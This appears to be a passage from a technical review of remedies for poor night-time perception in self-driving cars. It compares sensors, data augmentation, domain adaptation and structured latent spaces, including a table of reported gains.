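When noise, clipping or glare has destroyed the information, only better data can supply it. A high-dynamic-range camera combines short and long exposures, or uses pixels with different sensitivity. The short exposure preserves detail around a headlamp and the long one collects more light from the dark road. A dynamic range of 120 decibels means the brightest usable signal is a million times as strong as the darkest, compared with a thousand times for 60 decibels. Moving objects can blur or appear twice when the camera merges exposures taken at different times.

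Thermal cameras help with pedestrians but are much less useful for lane units, because lane paint is often nearly as warm as the asphalt. Lidar sends out its own laser pulses and measures their return, so it can locate a parked car without daylight. It doesn't show whether a brake light is red, and fog or heavy rain can scatter the pulses. *IAF-Net* (2026) also mentions event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of complete frames.

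*DarkDriving* indicates how much another sensor can add. Of two detectors trained on daytime nuScenes scenes, the camera-only BEVDepth had an average precision of 0.134 at night, and CRN, which adds radar, had 0.435. The networks also differ in design, so radar may not account for the whole gap. Extra sensors need calibration and usually new training labels, and they don't make the camera's features more stable.

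### Choosing between these remedies and a structured latent space

The gains below come from different tasks, so their sizes don't rank the remedies. They show what researchers have demonstrated for each one.

| Remedy | Main cause it treats | Data needed beyond labelled day images | Demonstrated gain at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statistics | Daylight statistics | Unlabelled images in the new light | From −2.1 to +7.2 points |
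| Augmentation | Brightness, colour cues | None | +12.3 points on everyday objects |
| Colour-invariant filter | Brightness | None | +3.9 to +11.4 points |
| Generated images | Few night images | Real night images to train the generator | 1 to 4 points fewer missed pedestrians |
| Day-to-night adaptation | Few night images | Unlabelled night images | +5.3 points in detection |
| Feature matching on pairs | Training objective | Lighting pairs | No isolated figure |
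| Pretrained encoder | Narrow visual cues | None for the driving task | Better driving, without a controlled day-night comparison |
| Extra sensors | Lost information | Recordings from the new sensors | Large, but with different networks |
| Structured latent space | Training objective | Concept labels, usually lighting pairs | No isolated figure for driving |

Structured latent spaces are easier to inspect than most of the alternatives, because the engineer knows which units should represent cars, can score them directly, and can swap the lighting part to see how the planner responds. With the alternatives, the engineer usually has to find a concept direction after training. A frozen encoder makes this easier, because a direction found once remains valid for every planner that uses the same features. Updating a network on the road makes it harder, since the direction may have changed by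 the next evening.

The alternatives to dividing the latent space have stronger evidence of better output at night, but mostly without stability scores. Wang and colleagues compared frozen features with augmentation but did not test structured latent spaces, while Plebe and Da Lio compared structured networks with ordinary segmentation networks but not with large pretrained encoders. No study seems to have compared structured and pretrained encoders on the same driving data. Such a study would train both on the same labelled scenes and lighting pairs, then compare the stability of their car values, their response to an added car and their driving at dusk. Adding a third network with both a pretrained encoder and a divided latent space would show whether combining the two approaches works better than either alone.

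The closest existing comparison suggests that filtering and named concepts can work together. In Keser and colleagues' safety monitor, the named concepts withstood changes in brightness only when Lengyel and colleagues' filter was applied first.
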